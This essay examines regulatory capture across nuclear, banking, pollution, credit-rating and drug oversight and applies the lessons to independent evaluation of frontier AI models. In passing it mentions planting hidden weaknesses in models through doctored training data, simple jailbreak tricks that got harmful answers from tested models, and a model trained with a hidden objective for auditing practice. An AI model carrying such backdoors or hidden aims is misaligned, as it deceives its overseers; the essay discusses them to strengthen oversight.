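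Carpenter and Moss would call this capture in the strict sense only with proof that the firms deliberately cultivated these attitudes and that the public lost by it. Kwak (2016) accepts that such proof is often unavailable, writing in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that he "completely" conceded the problem, since nobody has data on things like how often regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. One of his examples is a federal bank regulator that announced, while a Californian was suing Citibank over late fees, that such fees counted as interest. Citibank therefore had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business. The decision suited the banks very well, but a single set of rules arguably also makes credit cheaper for everybody.

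### Other reasons to side with a firm

An overseer may agree with a firm because the firm is right. In the earlier invented example, the sound overseer passes 87.5% of models, which is the answer developers want. A long run of agreement is therefore little help in judging whether an overseer has been captured. Its decisions in cases where the evidence went against the firm are more informative.

Incompetence is harder to distinguish from capture, because it too can lead an overseer to err mainly in firms' favour rather than in both directions. Inexperienced examiners tend to accept the explanations they hear, and those explanations come from the firm. The SEC's mistakes about Madoff all favoured him, although Kotz found no improper ties behind them.

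Political pressure can produce the same result. AISI lost early access to new models in September 2026 at the White House's request, and there is no sign that the developers wanted this. The pressure could still count as capture if a firm had lobbied politicians to apply it, but someone would have to trace it back to the firm.

### What the parliamentary commission found at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, the first in its history, under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and published its report in July 2012.

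The plant's regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which had given the whistleblower Kei Sugaoka's name to TEPCO a decade earlier. The agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose job included promoting nuclear power. The United States had separated nuclear regulation from promotion in the 1970s. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines and reviewed the agency's work. The parliamentary commission found that both bodies had neglected several protections.

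- **Earthquakes.** After the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its guidelines in 2006, the agency told operators to recheck their reactors. TEPCO put off finishing the work at Fukushima Daiichi until January 2016. When the earthquake came, it had made none of the necessary reinforcements to reactors 1 to 3, and the agency had tacitly accepted the delay.
- **Tsunamis.** From 2006 both the agency and TEPCO knew that a wave as high as the plant's grounds could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres, at a plant designed for less than 6. The agency knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger but gave it no specific instructions.
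- **Loss of power.** In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission told operators they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The parliamentary commission had to use its legal powers to get the documents.
- **Severe accidents.** Japan left most precautions against a meltdown to the companies' discretion. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. The Japanese agency learned of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO.

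The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It called the regulators' independence from the industry and its promoters a mockery. In a later paper, Kurokawa and a co-author described the failure as one of governance rather than engineering, under a legal framework that was "toothless and ineffective". They repeated the commission's conclusion that this was regulatory capture.

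### Does Fukushima meet the definition?

The first test is easy to pass, because few people would dispute that a nuclear safety agency should protect the public from meltdowns, and the regulators themselves chose the standard in the 2006 guidelines. An opponent of the standard could still argue that the reinforcements cost more than they were worth, but the agency never openly made that argument.

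There is also good evidence that the shift was repeated, as the second test requires. Over nearly two decades, the regulators delayed or weakened protections in several areas, and each time this saved the operators money or trouble.

The evidence on the third test is mixed. TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and help people who were suing it, and the commission found that it fought the rules through the electricity companies' lobby group. That shows both intent and action. The blackout papers are ambiguous because the regulator asked the operators for the excuse. The operators' willingness to supply one doesn't show that they had asked for the exemption. The exchange looks more like cultural capture, or like two groups of engineers who already agreed.

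The commission's evidence doesn't settle how much of the laxity the industry caused. Japan's government wanted nuclear power for its own reasons, and an agency inside the ministry that promoted it might have been lenient even if TEPCO had never lobbied anyone. The commission also said that the regulators' lack of expertise led to capture, which combines two problems. Better staff would address dependence on the operator's knowledge, but regulators who defer to avoid conflict need different incentives. In his foreword to the report's English edition, Kurokawa also blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority, and called the disaster "Made in Japan". If other Japanese officials would have acted the same way, as he suggested, lobbying explains less of the laxity.

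Carpenter and Moss require only that the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift, so Fukushima probably qualifies as capture. That doesn't mean that TEPCO's lobbying was the main cause, or that stricter regulators would have prevented the disaster. The commission thought the American measures might have prevented it, but could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged safety equipment before the tsunami arrived.

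Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole arrangement when corrosive capture is strong, and Japan did so. In September 2012 it abolished both bodies and created a new regulator outside the economy ministry. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a separate inquiry that looked back after ten years, describes another fault, one that moving an agency to a different ministry would not fix. Under "homework style" regulation, the authority sets an exercise, the operator completes it, and everyone treats a passing grade as a guarantee of safety. Even an honest overseer may then miss a danger that the exercise left out. The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and leave the method to the operator.

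### Examiners inside the banks

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to study why the New York Fed, which supervised several of the largest American banks, had not foreseen the financial crisis. Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, worked with eight senior officials of the New York Fed. Their report was confidential and became public only because a commission on the crisis subpoenaed it and put it online.

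In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) told the Senate that New York Fed officers had been excessively deferential to their superiors, and the whole organisation excessively deferential to the banks. People were afraid to speak up, and one said, "Ideas get vetted to death." According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), managers softened findings through layers of review and consensus decisions. One supervisor told Beim's team that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reported that senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark and he refused. In a passage quoted in CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), some interviewees blamed the deference on a lack of seniority, training and confidence among the officials who dealt with the banks.

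The examiners also had a reason to be gentle, since they worked inside the banks and relied on getting information from bankers. Many believed that "a non-confrontational style will enhance that process", according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Beim has some sympathy with this. Around 1980, when he ran a bank's investment banking department, the New York Fed sent a team to learn about swaps, a new kind of financial contract. He spent several hours explaining them, but the team left with only an elementary understanding. Beim says a supervisor can demand any document but has to talk to the people involved to find out what the numbers mean. If the relationship is hostile, the bank will hand over only the facts.

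Two years after Beim's report, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in September 2014. In Beim's account of the recordings, the lead supervisor, Michael Silva, tells colleagues that he will press Goldman hard over a transaction but becomes timid when the time comes to do it. Silva was one of the eight officials who had worked on the 2009 report, so his case suggests that knowing about deference is not enough to overcome it.

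The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. Her lawsuit failed in April 2014 on a point of law, so no court decided who was right about Goldman. *Senate Hearing 113-570* records that a Fed official had assured senators in 2011 that supervisors raised significant concerns "forcefully" with a bank's senior management. Dudley told the same hearing in November 2014 that a supervisor is less like a police officer on the beat than like a fire warden, who makes sure the building doesn't burn down. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the job is, since a fire warden can reasonably be on good terms with the building's owner. Still, the recordings are hard to reconcile with forceful supervision, even allowing that Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast.

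Beim told the Senate that he had found "a great deal of the weak form of regulatory capture", meaning timid enforcement of the rules. (Carpenter and Moss use "weak" to describe the size of the harm instead.) But he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. He also described little that the banks deliberately did to make examiners timid, so his account doesn't satisfy the third test. He suspected that many examiners hoped for jobs at the banks, which is a motive but not proof by the strict standard.

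A depositor may not care about the third test, because if examiners don't press the bank, its weaknesses go unrepaired whether or not the bank planned this. Carpenter and Moss wrote their standard for scholars who accuse an agency of capture, and they accept that it will miss some real cases. Somebody deciding whether to rely on an overseer needs a different standard. Trust is warranted only when there is good evidence that the overseer is reliable, and a failed accusation of capture doesn't provide that evidence.

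### Resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors permanently with the companies it oversees. Each American nuclear plant normally has at least two resident inspectors, who walk the site and read the logs. They see things that the company would tidy up before a visiting team arrived.

The commission has a written procedure on inspectors' objectivity to guard against over-familiarity. An inspector can usually stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Regional managers visit to watch the residents at work, and specialists come from outside for particular inspections. When residents find something that looks serious, people who don't work at the plant help decide how serious it is. At the New York Fed, by contrast, Segarra complained that the official who managed the relationship with Goldman also had great influence over what the examiners could conclude.

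The drawback of rotation is that reactors differ, so an inspector who has just learned the peculiarities of one has to start again at another. Seven years looks like a compromise between the time an inspector needs to get to know a plant and the time it takes to grow too close to the people who run it, though probably no one has measured the second.

The safeguards also don't guarantee anything. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors during the years when acid was eating through the lid of its reactor. The decision to let the reactor run past the deadline came from headquarters, where nobody saw the company's staff every day, so physical closeness was evidently not what made the commission reluctant to shut it down.

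### AISI's research partnerships

AISI cannot compel developers to do anything, so it has more reason than a bank examiner to stay on good terms with them. Its website lists "working with AI developers to ensure responsible development" among its aims. In December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a new research agreement under which the company shares models, data and ideas, and the two publish joint work on subjects such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning. AISI has also done research with Anthropic, including a 2025 study that found that about 250 doctored documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes.

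This work is useful, and AISI probably could not have done all of it alone. The company and the public also share an interest in studying a problem like doctored training data, since no developer wants strangers to sabotage its models. But the collaboration becomes a difficulty when AISI later has to test a product that its research partners built. All three of Kwak's influences are then present. AISI recruits from the companies, so its staff may see developers' researchers as colleagues. The companies also employ many of the most admired scientists in the field, and joint authors get to know each other.

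Nobody has shown that any of this has softened an AISI finding, so the case for calling AISI captured fails at the second of Carpenter and Moss's tests, before the question of intent arises. Some evidence suggests that AISI isn't deferential. Its directors told the prime minister in a November letter that current safety techniques have significant limitations, which developers would not welcome. But a warning about the whole industry does little harm to any one company. An adverse finding about a named product, published while the company is selling it, would be much stronger evidence. In its first test results, published in May 2024, AISI reported that simple tricks could get all five models to answer harmful requests, but it identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell which companies had made them. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart were publishing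 results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

If AISI and the developers use the same tests, they can compare results and spend less time arguing about what a score means. But a developer who knows the test can prepare for it, perhaps without intending to, and the score may then partly reflect that preparation. AISI can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret from developers, which is easier with tests it wrote alone than with tests it developed with them.

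Confidentiality terms matter more than friendships, because they can silence even an evaluator who has not become deferential. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which METR said was not true of its other published reports. A developer has good reason to check a report for trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but approval of the whole text also lets it object to conclusions. METR's disclosure at least allowed readers to take this into account. AISI could publish the equivalent terms of its own agreements, with any technical secrets removed, so that the public would know who can delete what from its reports.

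### Evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would place evaluators inside the companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training.

Inside evaluators could see much that testers who receive only a finished model cannot. They could watch a model during training, find out how the company uses it internally and notice whether engineers are worried. They would also learn about models the company never intends to release. Beim's visitors from the New York Fed, who spent only a few hours on swaps, show how little an occasional briefing can convey.

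The danger is that evaluators would then keep quiet about what they found. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outside team would find 50 of every 100 dangerous models and a team inside the companies would find 80. If the outside team reports everything, the inside team does better only if it reports more than 50 of its 80. That standard may be harder to meet than it sounds, because deference probably doesn't suppress findings at random. An evaluator who has lunch with the engineers every day will readily report a small fault, but will hesitate most over one that would delay a launch the company has spent billions on.

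It would help if evaluators inside a company collected evidence and sent it directly to a government office, where staff who have never met the engineers would judge it. The law could also specify in advance which results must go to that office, so that reporting them would not look like a betrayal. Rotating evaluators would be harder than rotating inspectors in nuclear power, because there are dozens of American reactor sites but only a handful of frontier developers. Those developers are all rivals, and an evaluator who moved from one to another would bring the first one's secrets. Seven-year postings would also be far too long, because models are out of date within months.

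Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He presumably meant the kind Stigler described, in which large firms welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that already employs safety teams would find it easier to comply than a new competitor. But like any accusation of capture, this one requires showing three things. The first is action by at least one firm, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has certainly asked for regulation. Sacks would still have to show that the rules would leave the public worse off, and that Amodei wants them for that reason. If Congress did pass such a law, the more pressing question would be whether the evaluators could do their job after several years of working inside the companies.

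### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators and firms both do best when they cooperate, meaning that the firm obeys the spirit of the rules and the regulator doesn't punish every slip. But cooperation depends on repeated dealings and on officials having discretion, and these conditions also make capture and corruption easier. Forbidding officials to get close to firms would therefore prevent useful cooperation as well as capture and corruption.

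Ayres and Braithwaite would instead add a third party, which they call "tripartism". A public-interest group would have access to all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. An official who wanted to do the firm a favour would have to do it in front of a group that could object. The firm would also have to win over two bodies instead of one. Trade unions already play a similar role in some workplaces, where elected safety representatives accompany government inspectors.

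The firm may capture the group as well. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the position should be open to challenge, so that a rival group can replace one that has become too lenient. They also recognise that a zealous group may block sensible compromises. Their case is strongest where the public has a clear stake and the group answers to its members, as with a union representative whose colleagues work next to a dangerous machine.

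The remedy is harder to apply to AI. A dangerous model affects everyone to some extent, so it isn't clear whom the group should represent. Few consumer organisations employ anyone who can interpret a biological weapons test, and people with that skill often come from the AI companies or hope to work there. Full access to the results would also give more people information that could help an attacker.

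The European Union tried a partial version of this when it drafted the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Around a thousand people took part, including academics and members of civil society groups. The companies also had their own workshops with the people leading the work, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the companies an unfair advantage. In any case, consulting many people on a code does not put an outside witness in the room when an overseer and a developer discuss a bad result.

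AISI could come closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind by letting one or two security-cleared people from outside both government and industry sit in when it discusses draft findings with a developer. They would need the expertise to follow the argument and the right to say publicly that they disagreed with the outcome, even if they could not reveal the details. AISI would need the developers' consent but no new legal powers, and a refusal would be worth knowing about.

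## Who pays and who chooses the overseer

The examiners Beim studied at the New York Fed worked in the banks' offices, but the banks didn't pay them and couldn't replace them. Many other overseers depend on the firms they examine for money, work, or both. These arrangements give overseers different reasons to be lenient, although critics tend to call all of these overseers compromised.

A drug company pays the FDA to review a new medicine. If the company dislikes the agency's questions, it can't ask another regulator for permission to sell in the United States, so the FDA can't lose the company's business by being strict. The industry as a whole can still bargain over the fees, and it has mainly bargained for faster reviews.

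A company that needs its accounts audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the contract to a more agreeable competitor, and an auditor known for leniency may win new clients.

AI developers often choose an evaluator without paying it. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models and computing credits. METR therefore wouldn't lose a fee by publishing a critical report, but the developer could deny it early access to the next model. An evaluator with nothing new to test would soon struggle to keep its staff and donors.

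| Arrangement | Example | What a strict overseer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Firms pay but cannot leave | FDA | Worse terms when its fees come up for renewal |
| Firms pay and choose | Company auditors, credit rating agencies | Losing this client and future ones |
| Firms choose but do not pay | METR | Losing access to the next model |

Letting developers choose their evaluators can do harm even if no evaluator lowers its standards. In the invented example of a thousand models, a hundred of them dangerous, suppose half of the evaluators are sound and half are lax. If models are assigned at random, a model that passes has about a 5.5% chance of being dangerous. But if developers have some idea which models are dangerous, they might send 90 of those 100 to lax evaluators, while the safe models still divide evenly. The evaluators would then pass 74 dangerous models instead of 50, and the chance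 that a passed model is dangerous would rise to about 8%, nearly as high as if every evaluator were lax.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

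The old system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than it should have cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors presumably never took them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and chose 233 at random for new ones, which differed in four ways:

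1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

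Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors weren't expecting it. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Most strikingly, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. At least 56% of the plants that passed on this pollutant were therefore over the limit when the colleges measured them, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a pass. Most of the auditors' figures for airborne particles were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

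Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully about plants that hadn't hired them. So the improvement can't just be due to more honest firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's record of punishment, since it rarely cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it unless the plant was far over the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme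 readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every plant under the new rules started it at the same time, so there was no comparison group under those rules without it. The researchers also warn that over a longer period the people doing the repeat readings might begin to collude with the auditors.

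The results are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, someone else could repeat an auditor's test of water from a drain ten days later with the same equipment. If two AI evaluators disagree about a model, one may just have written better instructions for it. Random assignment was also easier in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could do much the same job and the regulator could close a plant that refused to take part. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, as many of these auditors evidently did. But the experiment does show that professional qualifications and the threat of losing a certificate didn't keep auditors honest when the companies they audited could replace them.

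### Competition among credit rating agencies

American policymakers long hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Like a firm that chooses its overseer, the borrower usually chooses the rating agency and pays it, and wants a high rating. Investors use the rating for free and want it to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until Fitch expanded. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

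*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched investors' valuations of the bonds less closely. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

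One possible explanation is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. An agency may turn down a fee today to protect its reputation, because that reputation will bring in profits for years. If a competitor will take some of those profits anyway, the agency has less reason to turn down the fee.

Becker and Milbourn tested another explanation, that Fitch grew fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. They found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as elsewhere. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used different controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied government debt from 2000 to 2016,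 found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained ground but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings to win business.

The evidence is too mixed to show that competition generally lowers standards, but it gives little reason to expect competition alone to raise them. Competition works well when customers can tell good work from bad and want good work. A borrower shopping for a credit rating may be able to tell the difference, but it wants a high rating.

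### The fees that drug companies pay

In 1992, when the FDA was slow and short of reviewers, Congress first let it charge drug companies for reviews. A company pays a fee for an application and then a yearly fee for certain approved products. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* sets the fee for an application with new clinical data at about $4.7 million. Other industries, such as makers of medical devices, also pay fees. Fees made up $3.6 billion of the $6.8 billion in the FDA's budget proposal for 2026, or about 53%.

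Approving one more drug doesn't make the FDA richer, because the company owes the application fee whether the FDA approves the drug or not, and the law sets the total that the agency may collect. The figures above nonetheless alarm people who assume that an agency must please whoever pays it.

The industry's influence comes from the need to renew the fees. Congress authorises them for five years at a time, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with companies over how fast the agency will work. If the fees lapsed, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers. The National Law Review points out that all four of the main fee programmes expire by the end of the 2027 fiscal year, and that that year's proposed budget would make the agency even more reliant on industry money.

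In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Congress shortened the standard review deadline to ten months in 1997 and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs. The agency promised to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law forces the FDA to meet the deadlines, but officials who miss too many will have a harder time when the fees next come up for renewal.

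In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn used approval times going back to 1950 and found that, once the FDA had review deadlines, approvals bunched up just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. According to Carpenter's figures, as quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), these drugs were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons and two to seven times as likely to receive a serious new warning.

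The FDA disputed this almost immediately. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and its staff then told the journal that the data contained errors and that a correct analysis didn't support the conclusion. The authors corrected the data but maintained that the pattern remained. The original multiples are therefore unreliable, but the pattern may well be real. A larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

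The difficulty of the drugs doesn't seem to fully explain why those approved near the deadline caused more trouble. Difficult drugs probably take longer to review, so they might pile up near the deadline. But drugs approved after it should then have done at least as badly, and the 2008 study didn't find that they had.

Faster reviews also save lives when the drug is good. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from the earlier access the fee laws brought. Their extreme upper estimate of the years lost to drugs that were later withdrawn was about 56,000. Even if the deadlines made some decisions worse, the fees may well have been good for patients overall.

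Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter and his co-authors as saying that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as fast without the added risk. A government that wanted AI developers to fund their overseer could follow this advice by setting the fee in law for a long period and making no promise about review speed. AI evaluators already have to finish by a launch date that the developer sets.

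### Banks that could change supervisor

American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing a type of licence. A bank with a national licence answers to a federal agency, while one with a state licence answers to its state's banking department and a different federal agency. Both kinds of bank pay fees to the body that licenses them, so that body loses income when a bank leaves.

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-licensed banks. The schedule determines who comes next, so a bank can't arrange for the gentler examiner to visit when it is in trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors judged the same bank a year or so apart. Federal examiners were almost twice as likely to lower a bank's rating, and state examiners then reversed some of the reductions. In states where the gap between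 the two was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received in the financial crisis.

This doesn't prove that state supervisors were lenient in order to keep banks. The study found that they gave more weight to the local economy, where a harsh rating might reduce lending, and that they sometimes had fewer resources. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, tested the effect of choice more directly in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014). Banks that switched supervisors tended to get better ratings from their new supervisor but failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. Rezende concluded that supervisors were competing for banks.

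Washington Mutual shows how much a supervisor can depend on one bank. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency funded by fees from the institutions it examined, supervised this savings bank, which had about $300 billion in assets. A Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue. Examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, many of them in its home lending. But the agency kept the bank at the second-best of five ratings until February 2008 and resisted the federal deposit insurer's push for a lower one. The agency's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. The bank collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

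The agency's leaders also believed in light supervision, so the fees are not the only explanation. But they had watched other institutions change supervisors, and in 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, had left a rival agency to join them. After the crisis, Congress abolished the agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and made it much harder for a bank to switch supervisors while under a serious enforcement order. A similar rule would be useful for AI. If an evaluator has reported a serious problem, the developer shouldn't be able to take the model to another evaluator until the first one has checked the fix.

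### Who selects and pays AI evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that is mostly voluntary. Private evaluators depend on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. OpenAI, for example, said in November 2025 that it offers to pay its outside testers or cover their computing costs, that no payment depends on the result, and that some testers decline the money. Those terms remove the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but testers who are paid can still hope for another contract.

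Evaluators who refuse payment still accept a good deal from developers. Brundage and colleagues list what they usually work with:

- a few weeks with a new model before launch, and often only days;
- contracts that few outsiders ever see;
- the ordinary connection that customers use, with little view of the model's internal workings or its training data;
- no guarantee, in many cases, that the developer won't train on the test questions, which would make the next test easier to pass;
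- low limits on how many questions they can send, and models that change during the test.

An evaluator that finds these terms too poor can refuse, but then the public gets no outside test unless the developer finds a less demanding evaluator. Brundage and colleagues conclude that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger future access, but they don't document a case of this. An outsider would find it very hard to detect, because the result would be a slightly milder sentence in a report that only the evaluator and the developer saw in draft.

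Government institutes also depend on developers' choices. Taxpayers fund AISI, so no developer can cut its budget, but a developer decides whether AISI gets a model before launch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that under the code, developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access. This reduces the evaluator's costs, but the developer still picks the evaluator.

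The external auditors that six American companies have promised to hire will probably have the weakest position. Unless the companies agree to an unusual arrangement, they will both choose and pay these auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a remedy much like the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers couldn't choose lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones, and auditors would have nothing to gain by pleasing them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a private version run by an independent non-profit, which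 would manage a pooled fund and select and pay the assessors.

The federal plan's weakness is that the fee is optional. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, or leave after receiving one, so the clearinghouse itself would have to keep its members happy, perhaps by accrediting only auditors that developers find tolerable. Congress could remove that pressure by making membership compulsory for the largest developers, which would put the clearinghouse in roughly the FDA's position.

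There may also be too few auditors for random assignment to make much difference. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety tests of frontier models. Evaluators also specialise; SecureBio, for example, works on biological risks. If a clearinghouse had only two qualified candidates for a biology audit, a developer could guess fairly well which one it would get. The fees might help by paying for new auditors to enter the field, which is one of the plan's aims.

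A clearinghouse would also need to check the auditors' work, since assignment alone wouldn't stop a lazy auditor from doing too little. It could have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, if the developer kept the same version of the model available. It could also do something that would be difficult in a factory: deliberately train a flaw into a model and see whether the auditors find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams identified the hidden aim that the company had trained into a model. If a clearinghouse regularly mixed such models in with the real ones, it could pay auditors by what they caught, and it would get the evidence about evaluators that the public most lacks.

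### Audits, licences and the British roadmap

Brundage and colleagues propose private audits of the whole company, with public supervision of the auditors. Auditors would test what a developer sells and also examine how it protects its models from theft and makes safety decisions. They would have to disclose their financial ties to developers and work on standard terms, so that a developer couldn't shop for an auditor that asks for less. A new body would inspect the auditors and could take away their accreditation.

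That body would resemble the one Congress created for company auditors after the Enron scandal. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, and inspections are meant to make the risk of being lenient outweigh an auditor's wish to keep a client. The proposal would set the same two incentives against each other. The paper lists several possible sources of payment, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but recommends none because there is so little evidence about which works best.

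The paper finds insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That incentive extends only to losses the insurer has agreed to cover, and no policy is likely to cover a catastrophe in full. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that insisted on a very strict audit might lose a developer to another insurer.

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs an institute that promotes such audits. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Several of the paper's other contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if audits became common. This may help to explain why the paper favors private auditors over a larger public institute, though it doesn't refute the paper's arguments. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine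 auditing systems in fields such as aviation and nuclear security. They recommend instead that public bodies run the most sensitive tests, those that need access to a model's internals, and leave more routine ones to private auditors. They reason that auditors have an incentive to be lenient when firms select them, because they want to be selected again, and an incentive to do good work when a public body appoints them. Their study describes how the systems are built but doesn't measure which of them catch more problems.

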